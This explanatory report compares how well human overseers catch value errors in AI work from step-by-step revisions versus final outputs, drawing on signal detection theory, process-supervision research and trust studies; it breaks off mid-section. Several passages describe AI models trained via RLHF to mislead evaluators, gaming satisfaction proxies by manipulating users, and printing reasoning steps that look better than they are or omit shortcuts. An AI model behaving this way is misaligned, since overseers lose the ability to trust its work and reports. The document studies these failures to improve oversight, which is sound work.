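# Do people catch value errors in AI work better from step-by-step revisions or from the final output?

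## What is being compared and how detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person, the overseer, check what an AI system produces, with the power to accept, reject or correct it. AI systems now draft policies, write software and fill in spreadsheets, and whoever designs the checking has to decide how much of the work the overseer sees. In final-output review, the overseer judges only the finished work. The alternative is to show the steps that led to it as well. The choice has some legal weight in Europe, where the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, names over-reliance on a system's output as a danger. This report is about one kind of flaw, work that serves the wrong values, and which of the two views makes people more likely to notice it.

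Take an invented case. A company asks an AI to make its hiring policy shorter and more consistent, and the AI makes six edits.

| Edit | Reason for it | Effect on someone with a child or parent to care for |
|---|---|---|
| "Relevant experience" becomes "three years' unbroken experience" | Managers get a clear test | A career break counts against them |
| Interviews move to between 5 and 7 pm | The same panel can meet everyone | The hours clash with care at home |
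| The written task gets a 24-hour deadline | Everyone has equal time | They cannot clear a day at short notice |
| "Can travel at short notice" joins the scoring sheet | Managers asked for it | They lose points |
| The paragraph inviting applicants to explain gaps goes | The panel sees fewer personal details | They cannot account for the break |
| Part-time options move from the advert to the offer letter | The advert gets shorter | They may never apply |

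A reasonable manager could approve any one of these. Together they make a policy under which carers do worse at almost every stage, even though one of the company's own principles is that caring duties should not count against an applicant. This is a value error, meaning that the work serves the wrong aim or breaks a principle the overseer holds, even if its facts and logic are sound.

Suppose the same text also gives the weights on the scoring sheet as 40, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which add up to 110. That is a capability error, a flaw of fact, logic or execution. Anyone who adds the weights will find it, and nobody will dispute it. To find the value error, an overseer has to know the principle, think about applicants not mentioned in the text, and judge that the disadvantage is large enough to matter. Two careful managers could disagree on the last point.

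*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, makes a similar distinction for an AI that rates job applicants from interviews. It lists the risk of misjudging people when the audio is poor separately from the risk of discriminating against people whose first language is not English. It also has overseers check the system on both individual applicants and whole groups, which makes sense, since a pattern of discrimination may not show in any single score.

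Each view of the hiring policy leaves something out. The finished text puts the requirements for unbroken experience, evening interviews and short-notice travel on one page, where an overseer might notice the pattern, but it doesn't show that a paragraph was deleted. An overseer who goes through the edits sees the deletion, but sees the other five changes one at a time, each with a good reason, which makes the pattern harder to notice.

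### What counts as a step

"Showing the steps" can mean showing successive versions of the work, a reasoning trace or an action trace, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The hiring example has successive versions. An incremental revision is one of the series of changes that bring a piece of work to its final form. Software usually shows it as a diff, which marks what one version adds to and removes from another. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of AI editing in scientific writing, gives an example in which the AI changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent water". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a correct claim false. The change is easy to spot when the two versions are side by side, but in the finished paper "exactly 1.5 percent" looks like any other measurement.

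A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before or alongside its answer. For the hiring policy it might contain a paragraph weighing whether to keep the invitation to explain gaps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, separate the trace from its representation, meaning the form in which a user sees it: a plain list of steps, say, or a plan followed by its execution. (Whether the steps shown are the ones that produced the output is a further matter, known as faithfulness.)

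An action trace is the record of what an AI agent did, such as opening pages or changing files. Here it might show that the AI read last year's applicant data and then altered the scoring template.

Only the successive versions contain the work itself. A model can write thoughtfully about carers in its reasoning, or take only proper actions, and still produce a policy that nobody should adopt, like the one above. Most experiments relevant to oversight appear to show people reasoning traces or action traces, though nobody seems to have counted, so much of the evidence about revisions has to come by analogy.

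A few studies show people AI edits one at a time. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested a text editor in which an AI proposed changes to a travel agency's emails. About half the changes were deliberately inaccurate. The 35 participants saw each change in place and could dismiss it, but they kept out only 23.4 percent of the inaccurate ones. When the editor also warned them about new information and suggested web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5 percent. *TreeWriter* (2026), which describes a tool for long documents, found that writers liked having the AI's changes highlighted but often accepted them without a close look. So people can see an edit without examining it, even when the flaw is purely factual. Neither study planted value errors.

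### Measuring detection

The rise from 23.4 to 43.5 percent may reflect better checking, but the comparison of the two tasks in *Beyond the Chat* doesn't include how often people dismissed accurate edits. That rate matters because an overseer who rejected all AI work would catch every flaw in it. If people also dismissed accurate edits more often, the warnings may only have made them warier of all edits.

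Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book on perception, deals with this by using two rates together. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly flags. The theory supposes that every item strikes the overseer as suspect to some degree, that flawed items do so more on average, and that the overseer objects once the feeling passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the overseer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed item and the average sound one, in units of their spread, so it measures how well the overseer tells them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. In the standard form, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states it:

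d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A high c means the overseer objects only when strongly suspicious. When c is zero, the threshold is at the midpoint, and when c is negative, the overseer objects readily.

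In a hypothetical example, an AI writes 100 texts, 20 of them flawed, and three groups of overseers each see the texts in a different way.

| What overseers see | Flawed texts flagged (of 20) | Sound texts flagged (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Steps that arouse suspicion | 14 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Steps that reassure | 7 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.02 |

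For the final output alone, the hit rate is 10/20, or 0.50, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10. So d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and c is half of 1.28, or 0.64.

Of the two groups that see steps, the suspicious overseers catch 14 flawed texts and the reassured ones catch 7, but the suspicious group's d′ is slightly lower. Its members catch more because they are readier to object, which also produces 20 false alarms instead of 4. Counting only catches would therefore make this look like a large success. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, because it ranks the group that misses the most flaws first. The reassured overseers get 83 of the 100 texts right, the final-output group 82 and the suspicious group 74.

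The same problem affects overreliance, the most common measure in research on AI advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define it as agreeing with an AI even when it is incorrect, and contrast it with underreliance, the failure to accept a correct answer. In the table, overreliance is lower among the suspicious overseers, who accept 6 of 20 flawed texts, than among the reassured ones, who accept 13 of 20, although the two groups are equally good at telling good work from bad.

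Extra suspicion can still be useful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a threshold set wrongly for the stakes, with reflexive suspicion as the opposite mistake, and warns that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion. Let β be the number of sound texts per flawed text, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. In the standard model, the criterion that minimizes expected harm is then c = ln(β)/d′. With four sound texts to each flawed one and equally harmful errors, β is 4 and the best c is about 1.1, close to the reassured overseers' criterion. If the ratio of texts stays the same but a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best c is 0, close to the suspicious group's criterion. Either display could therefore be better, depending on how bad it is to let a flawed policy through, and with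 value errors people may well disagree about that too.

A pattern like the invented one has appeared in real data, with AI models as the overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The recommendation and the customer reviews stayed the same, and only the attached account of how the assistant had done its checking changed, from none to a seven-step walkthrough and beyond. When the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, the models wrongly rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations with no account attached and 60 percent with the detailed one. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, and accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. Labeling the reviews considerably reduced false alarms, but in three of the five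 models false alarms still rose as the account grew longer. The researchers estimate that the detailed account is worth including only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

The experiment is weaker evidence about discrimination than those figures suggest. The review that exposed each error was always on the screen and the models caught almost every error, so d′ depends on a handful of misses. At a hit rate of 100 percent, z has no finite value, and researchers have to add half a count to the hits to get a number. A flaw that no sentence reveals, like the one in the hiring policy, would be a very different test. People may also differ from models and become less watchful when they read a trace that would make a model suspicious.

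The way reasoning is displayed clearly affects how well people detect errors in it. Lim and colleagues gave 50 participants reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a planted calculation or premise error. When the reasoning appeared as a plain sequence of steps, participants saw errors in 7.7 percent of the correct traces and identified the faulty step in 95.5 percent of the flawed ones. When it appeared as a chain of subproblems, false alarms rose to 20.8 percent and correct identification fell to 90.5 percent. The overall favourite was a format that gave the plan first and then carried it out, but it produced 19.2 percent false alarms and only 57.1 percent correct identification. A format that gave a direct answer without unfolded reasoning produced 12.5 percent false alarms and 60 percent correct identification. It is a poor baseline for reviewing final output, because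 participants had to identify a faulty step and a direct answer has hardly any steps. Finding a faulty step is also different from recognising that the finished work is bad.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which writing down reasons improved students' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell flawed AI suggestions from sound ones. Each of 129 students wrote a short research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for revising it. Four were deliberately flawed, such as one that cited an invented theory and another that recommended irrelevant data. Students who did not have to give reasons accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions and 81 percent of the sound ones. Those who had to write a reason for each choice accepted 41 and 86 percent. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm,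 these pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.5 without written reasons and 1.3 with them. General wariness cannot explain the improvement, because the students who wrote reasons accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions. Both groups saw the same proposed edits, however, so the improvement came from having to write reasons.

### When the flaw is a matter of values

All of these calculations require someone to decide in advance which items are flawed. This is easy for a sum but harder for unfairness. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, a conceptual paper with no experiment, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs and propose signal detection theory as a framework for both. Sensitivity is how well a person detects errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report one given the evidence they perceive. Features of the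 task, the system and the person can affect either. They say the theory applies straightforwardly to inaccuracy, but for unfairness someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

That choice can change the score even when the overseers' judgments stay the same. The invented group that saw only final outputs flagged 18 texts, 10 of them flawed. Suppose a stricter standard of fairness reclassifies 10 of the 80 sound texts as flawed, including 5 of the group's 8 false alarms. The same 18 flags are now 15 hits out of 30 and 3 false alarms out of 70, and d′ rises from 1.28 to 1.72. Experimenters studying value errors therefore have to fix the standard before anyone starts reviewing, and ideally choose one that the overseers share. Otherwise a low score may only reflect the overseers' disagreement with the experimenter about carers.

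A short search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no experiment that does this and also compares the two views. Such an experiment would plant value errors in both the finished work and the revisions behind it, and have a different group judge each. One may exist anyway, for example in the literature on hiring or professional ethics.

The closest study the search found is about spreadsheets. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent called PISTA that pauses after each meaningful change, explains it, shows the formula and lets the user correct it. Sixteen people used PISTA on one financial task and, on another, a version without these features that made all its changes and then summarised them. They found an average of 2.12 issues per session with the steps and 1.75 without, and finished about half of the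 subtasks either way. The issue count includes problems that the tool itself flagged. There is no false-alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated. Users could also edit and question the steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing them. Participants said they trusted PISTA more, and one said that because of this they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The tasks involved lookups, totals and duplicate rows, and none gave the agent a principle it could violate.

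There is so little direct evidence that four positions remain plausible. Supporters of supervising each step, including Sabouri and colleagues, hold that people recognise a flaw most easily at the point where it enters the work, which would show up as a higher d′. Sceptics answer that visible reasoning raises trust more than detection, so c goes up and d′ stays roughly the same. Others worry about drift, where an overseer who compares each version only with the one before may approve a series of small changes that lead to a result they would have refused outright. In their work on AI explanations, Vasconcelos and colleagues take the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. On this view, steps help when they make checking easy and do little when reading them is as much work as judging the finished text.

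## The case for supervising each step

Much of the case for showing people an AI's steps began as advice about training. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave that advice in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation working on AI for literature reviews. Outcome supervision gives a system feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. For example, a company training an AI to advise it on trades, product launches and hiring could use outcome supervision and reward advice that later made money. With process supervision, it would instead reward advice that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged sound beforehand.

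### Outcomes that are missing or gamed

Stuhlmüller and Byun begin with tasks whose outcomes nobody can check in time, such as forecasting decades ahead, setting government policy and long-term planning. The invented hiring policy has the same problem. The company might need years of applications to see that carers were doing worse, and its records would leave out carers who read the advert but never applied. People often trust such work because they understand the method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood, and archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them.

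Where a measure of the outcome does exist, a capable system may learn to game it. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train on proxies, and a proxy does not fully separate what is good from what seems good. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Their reported satisfaction would rise, although most of them would object if they knew. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no later reward for having changed their preferences.

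*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence that training can make errors harder for people to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve, then train the language model to score well on it. The researchers used RLHF to train two small models. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and the other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. The programming model's reward imitated the simple tests people tend to run. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

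The trained models got hardly any more problems right, but their mistakes were more convincing. On QuALITY, evaluators approved 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it. On APPS, the figure rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The researchers call this the false positive rate, though in signal detection terms these errors are misses. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increases, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students thought of.

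This is good evidence that optimising for approval can make approval a less reliable measure, but weaker evidence that showing steps would help. On QuALITY, evaluators already had the model's argument for its answer, and that argument helped mislead them. After training, it was more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Wen and colleagues did not test feedback on individual steps as a remedy. Their main measures also leave out how often evaluators rejected correct answers, so some of the rise may have occurred because evaluators were more willing to approve answers in general.

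The argument's last premise is that people can judge steps in advance if each step is small and makes sense on its own. Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate this with the question of whether to take iron supplements. An AI could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. Someone who doesn't know whether iron will help them can still check whether a study was randomised.

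The outcome of the hiring policy is what happens to applicants, while the final output is the text, which a manager can also judge before adopting it. The lack of outcome data is therefore a reason not to wait for results, but it does not favour reading the edits over reading the finished policy. To prefer the edits, one has to believe that people judge the parts of a piece of work better than the whole. The iron example makes this plausible where each part has a clear test, but "Is this edit fair to people the text doesn't mention?" is a much less clear test than "Was this trial randomised?"

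### From step labels to a reward model

The best-known experiments on process supervision used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people can check the steps. In Uesato and colleagues' method, an annotator sees a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marks the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. A process-supervised reward model is a language model trained to predict these labels. An outcome-supervised reward model is trained on solutions in which every step has the same label, based on whether the final answer was right.

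Developers can use either kind of reward model to train another model or to pick the best of many attempts. In the version that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, adopted, the score of a solution is the estimated probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the reward model's probability that step i is correct. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.30, the score falls to about 0.28, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score even when its final answer is plausible. The formula also slightly penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.98 score only 0.67.

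Uesato and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback on school-level word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
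| Imitation of worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for correct final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with feedback on each step got the right answer about as often as models trained on final answers, but they reached it through faulty reasoning much less often. One model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct number of face masks, so anyone who checked only that number would have missed the error.

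The outcome-supervised reward model's predictions matched the human step labels surprisingly well, agreeing with them 85 percent of the time, compared with only 77 percent for the outcome labels it was trained on. Training a model against its scores, instead of directly on final answers, cut flawed reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect these results are partly specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. If they are right, outcome feedback should work less well for value errors than it did for mathematical ones.

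Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with models based on GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers showed labellers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since obvious failures would have done little to improve it. Given 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark, the process-supervised reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems. On more than 200 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts at each, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

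The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so those figures are an imperfect comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of feedback, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. They attribute this to step labels showing where a long solution goes wrong, which the model otherwise has to infer.

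These results are all about trained models, and neither experiment measured whether a person catches more errors when shown the steps. In the large OpenAI comparison, a program supplied the outcome feedback by checking the final answer, so no person judged the finished work. The people who labelled steps had a reference solution in the earlier study and the correct final answer in the later one. An overseer usually lacks such help, and no answer key exists for the hiring policy.

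Multiplying the step scores also relies on the fact that a mathematical solution is sound if every step is sound. This doesn't always hold for values, since a manager could defend each of the six edits to the hiring policy and still reject the result.

Later work has weakened the case for collecting step labels by hand. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, point to methods that derive step scores automatically from outcomes, and to successful training on outcomes alone. One such method has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it succeeds. This saves a great deal of human labour, but the step scores will miss anything the outcome measure misses. If the measure ignores carers, for example, the step scores will too. Process-supervised reward models also seem to generalise poorly beyond mathematics, where developers have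 mostly trained and tested them, according to the review of earlier research in *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025).

### Objections to supervising steps

A process made of understandable parts may still be hard to understand as a whole. Someone who knows what goal a system learned to pursue, and in what environment, might predict its failures more easily than the failures of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. It is probably also easier to automatically generate inputs that make the trained system fail, and so to guard against them. On this view, people should spend their limited time on specifying the outcome better.

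In the hiring case, the company could invent pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they have someone to care for, run each pair through the finished policy and compare the results. This would expose the pattern without anyone reading an edit. But someone would first have to think of carers, whereas a manager reading the edits might notice the deleted paragraph about gaps without having carers in mind. Uesato and colleagues suggest as a general rule that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure, and process feedback suits the rest. Most value errors lack such a measure, though a test like the one with paired applicants can provide one for some of them. Uesato and colleagues also concede that process feedback requires more expertise. For example, software can optimise a chip layout for power and area, but only a specialist could judge whether each placement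 was good.

A different worry is about what happens between the steps. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author imagines an AI working out how to make cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, thinks again and prints another. The printed steps look like a process, but each is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen. Auditors who reward good-looking steps are training the AI to print steps that look better than they are, and perhaps eventually to mislead the auditors. (Penalties on written reasoning raise a similar problem, since a model may learn to leave a shortcut out of its account while still taking it.)

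The author accepts all this and still thinks the method solves one problem. In the version the post defends, the AI has no access to the outside world while it thinks, people judge a sample of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and their feedback applies only to the thinking since the previous step. The training therefore never rewards the AI for the real-world success of a harmful action, which helps address the worry that AI systems will learn to seek power. It helps much less with finding value errors, because a step that looks better than it is may be exactly what the overseer needs to catch. The author also expects the method to be very costly, and thinks that a powerful AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant.

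Jia and colleagues question whether learning needs step feedback at all. They consider a learner with records of many runs of a task, each H steps long. Under process supervision it sees a reward for every step, and under outcome supervision only the total. They prove that the learner can estimate the step rewards from the totals, and that its error in predicting how well a new strategy will do is at most of the order of

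H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / N )

N is the number of runs, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is large when the new strategy often leads to situations and actions that are rare in the records.

An estimate that overrates the beginning of a run and underrates the end by the same amount can still fit that run's total. But when many runs pass through the same intermediate situation by different routes, those errors cannot keep cancelling, so they show up in the totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. In this bound, with everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps multiplies the runs needed by eight.

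The proof assumes that the records cover the relevant situations well, that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. The coverage assumption is hard to meet with language models. If the current situation includes all the text so far, different runs seldom share one, and as Jia and colleagues note for one common training method, most of the advantage disappears. The sum assumption also looks doubtful for value errors, since the evening interviews and the 24-hour deadline may do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. And the learner in the theorem receives the true total, whereas an overseer who misses a value error reports a total that is too high. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that training needs expensive step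 labels, but it has little bearing on what a person will notice.

### How well people judge steps

Process supervision also needs people who can tell a good step from a bad one, and on that the evidence is mixed. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's κ ("kappa"):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, κ was 0.915 when two annotators looked for the first wrong step in a solution. That is excellent, though slightly inflated because the researchers had already removed the least consistent annotators. Most of the solutions they checked came from problems that the model tended to get wrong. When the final answer was correct and annotators judged whether the whole solution was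 sound, κ fell to 0.34. They agreed 87 percent of the time, but because most solutions were sound, chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement.

The raters disagreed enough to blur the main results. On average, they found flawed reasoning behind 19.8 percent of correct answers. That figure would be 7.9 percent if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 percent if one rater was enough. Uesato and colleagues think a wrong answer usually contains a fairly clear mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Value errors are probably more like the subtle flaws, since the finished work can look good.

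Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found a similar gap for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. At least two people reviewed each of 106 recordings of an agent at work. They judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and scored how well the agent had handled each part of it, without blaming it for obstacles such as a login page it had no password for. Agreement between reviewers (κ) was 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on the process. Reviewers saw the agent's actions in both cases, so the study doesn't compare seeing the steps with seeing only the result. But it suggests that people find it harder to agree on how well an agent worked than on whether it did what was asked.

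Their guidelines also cover a failure close to a value error, in which an agent does what the user asked but adds something the user would probably object to, such as an unrequested warranty on an order. Rosset and colleagues' automated checker looks for such additions in a separate pass over the agent's actions, because criteria written in advance rarely anticipate them. When reviewers later saw the checker's verdicts and reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure after the checker pointed out a problem they had missed. So even with the whole recording available, reviewers overlooked failures until the checker directed them to the right place, although some may simply have deferred to it.

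Expertise and effort help reviewers catch errors. Gull and colleagues built a benchmark of engineering problems from 150 templates, each of which generates a problem and a worked solution. Before certifying the templates, fifteen specialists reviewed them with a few deliberately defective ones mixed in. They did not know which were defective, and they worked an example of each template by hand before looking at its solution. The specialists rejected every planted defect in their own field, in all 60 judgments. This result is closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary oversight would achieve, because few managers would draft their own hiring policy before reading the AI's.

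AI checkers did much worse on the same kind of material. Gull and colleagues' automatic checks, one of which used an AI judge, found only 36 percent of the flawed steps that specialists had marked inside correct answers from several language models. The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers. The checks that recompute numbers caught none, and each of four AI judges called at most about a third of them errors. A misstated rule resembles a value error in that every calculation after it can be correct. Seeing the step where the wrong rule enters helps only a reviewer who already knows the right one.

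## The case that visible reasoning raises trust more than detection

A reviewer who doesn't know the right rule still has to accept or reject the step, and may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Sceptics of visible reasoning think this happens often. They think seeing an AI's steps makes people more willing to accept its work, whether or not it is flawed, and does much less to help them find the flaws.

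### Ease of reading and belief

Processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, can affect what they believe even when the content stays the same. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on white and some in hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict. They judged the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true.

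Fluency tends to matter most when people have little other information, according to *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*. This may be partly because easy reading feels good. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes a model by Topolinski and Strack in which unexpectedly easy processing causes a brief, faint pleasure that people then use in intuitive judgments. In one experiment, people's smiling muscles were slightly more active when they read three words that belonged together than when they read three that didn't.

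A language model's steps are usually grammatical and orderly, like a competent person's explanation of a decision. Someone who follows every sentence may feel they have checked the argument when they have only understood it. In the hiring example, the reason given for requiring three years' unbroken experience was that it gives managers a clear test. That reason is true and easy to follow, but it leaves out carers.

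The analogy with yellow text is limited. The colour of a statement carries no information about its truth, but a reasoning trace may carry a good deal, so a reader who believes the answer more after reading the trace may be right to. A long, rambling trace may also be hard to read. Still, there is some evidence that length alone persuades. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording better reflected the model's own confidence, users came closer to matching the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so explanations can also help.

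### Trust without better performance

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems modelled on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and let them consult an AI chat before answering each one. The researchers picked problems that the AI got right about half the time, so someone who always followed it would score about 5. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace, then had to press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. Afterwards, people estimated their own scores and rated both their trust in the AI and how interesting and exciting the interaction had been, which the researchers call hedonic appeal.

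| What people saw | Problems solved (of 10) | Own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) | Hedonic appeal (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 | 1.32 |
| Summary with answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 | 1.31 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because OpenAI's GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust by about 0.3 of a standard deviation and had no detectable effect on scores. The sceptics would expect this, although the summaries also did no measurable harm.

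People who saw full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than those who saw only answers. The drop could come from the length of the trace, from the model or from the button. GPT-5 shows only summaries of its reasoning, so for the full-trace group the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which shows all of it. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have made different mistakes or written in different styles. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before they saw the answer.

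All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group, but only because its members solved fewer. The change of model therefore makes this result harder to interpret too.

Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated themselves. Both trace groups found the interaction more appealing, and people who found it more appealing did so more. Once the analysis accounted for appeal, trust did little more to predict overestimation. The researchers interpret this as a fluency effect, in which people mistake a pleasant, coherent exchange for a good performance of their own. The evidence is only correlational, because the study did not vary how easy the text was to read. Trust and appeal were also closely related (r = 0.65), and people rated both after finishing,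 so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the task more for that reason.

The study reports total scores and doesn't separate the problems the AI got right from those it got wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight two-choice factual questions and gave them responses from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer. Others added a paragraph of explanation, which the researchers got by asking ChatGPT why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

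Without links to sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent, and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. On average, people thought the explanations justified wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) about as well as right ones (5.52). When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent when it included one.

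In signal detection terms, disagreeing with a wrong answer is a hit and disagreeing with a right one is a false alarm. Explanations cut the hit rate from 21.8 to 17.2 percent and the false alarm rate from 32.8 to 21.8 percent. The criterion c, which measures reluctance to disagree, rose from 0.61 to 0.86, while d′, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, went from −0.33 to −0.17. The d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. People seem to have become readier to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, without getting worse at telling the difference.

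Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if each answer counts as independent, so the rise could be chance. The evidence for a rise in agreement with right answers is much stronger. Explanations don't always have this effect, since people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself or came with sources.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

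Most of Kim and colleagues' participants had no knowledge of their own to check the explanation against, but an overseer looking for value errors usually has some. The manager in the hiring example knows about the company's principle on caring duties, even if the AI ignored it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people playing hiring managers to predict whether invented candidates would be hired. The correct outcomes came from a model that combined scores for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. For each candidate, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's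 recommendation with no reasoning, one paragraph of reasoning or a longer version of it, and then made a final prediction.

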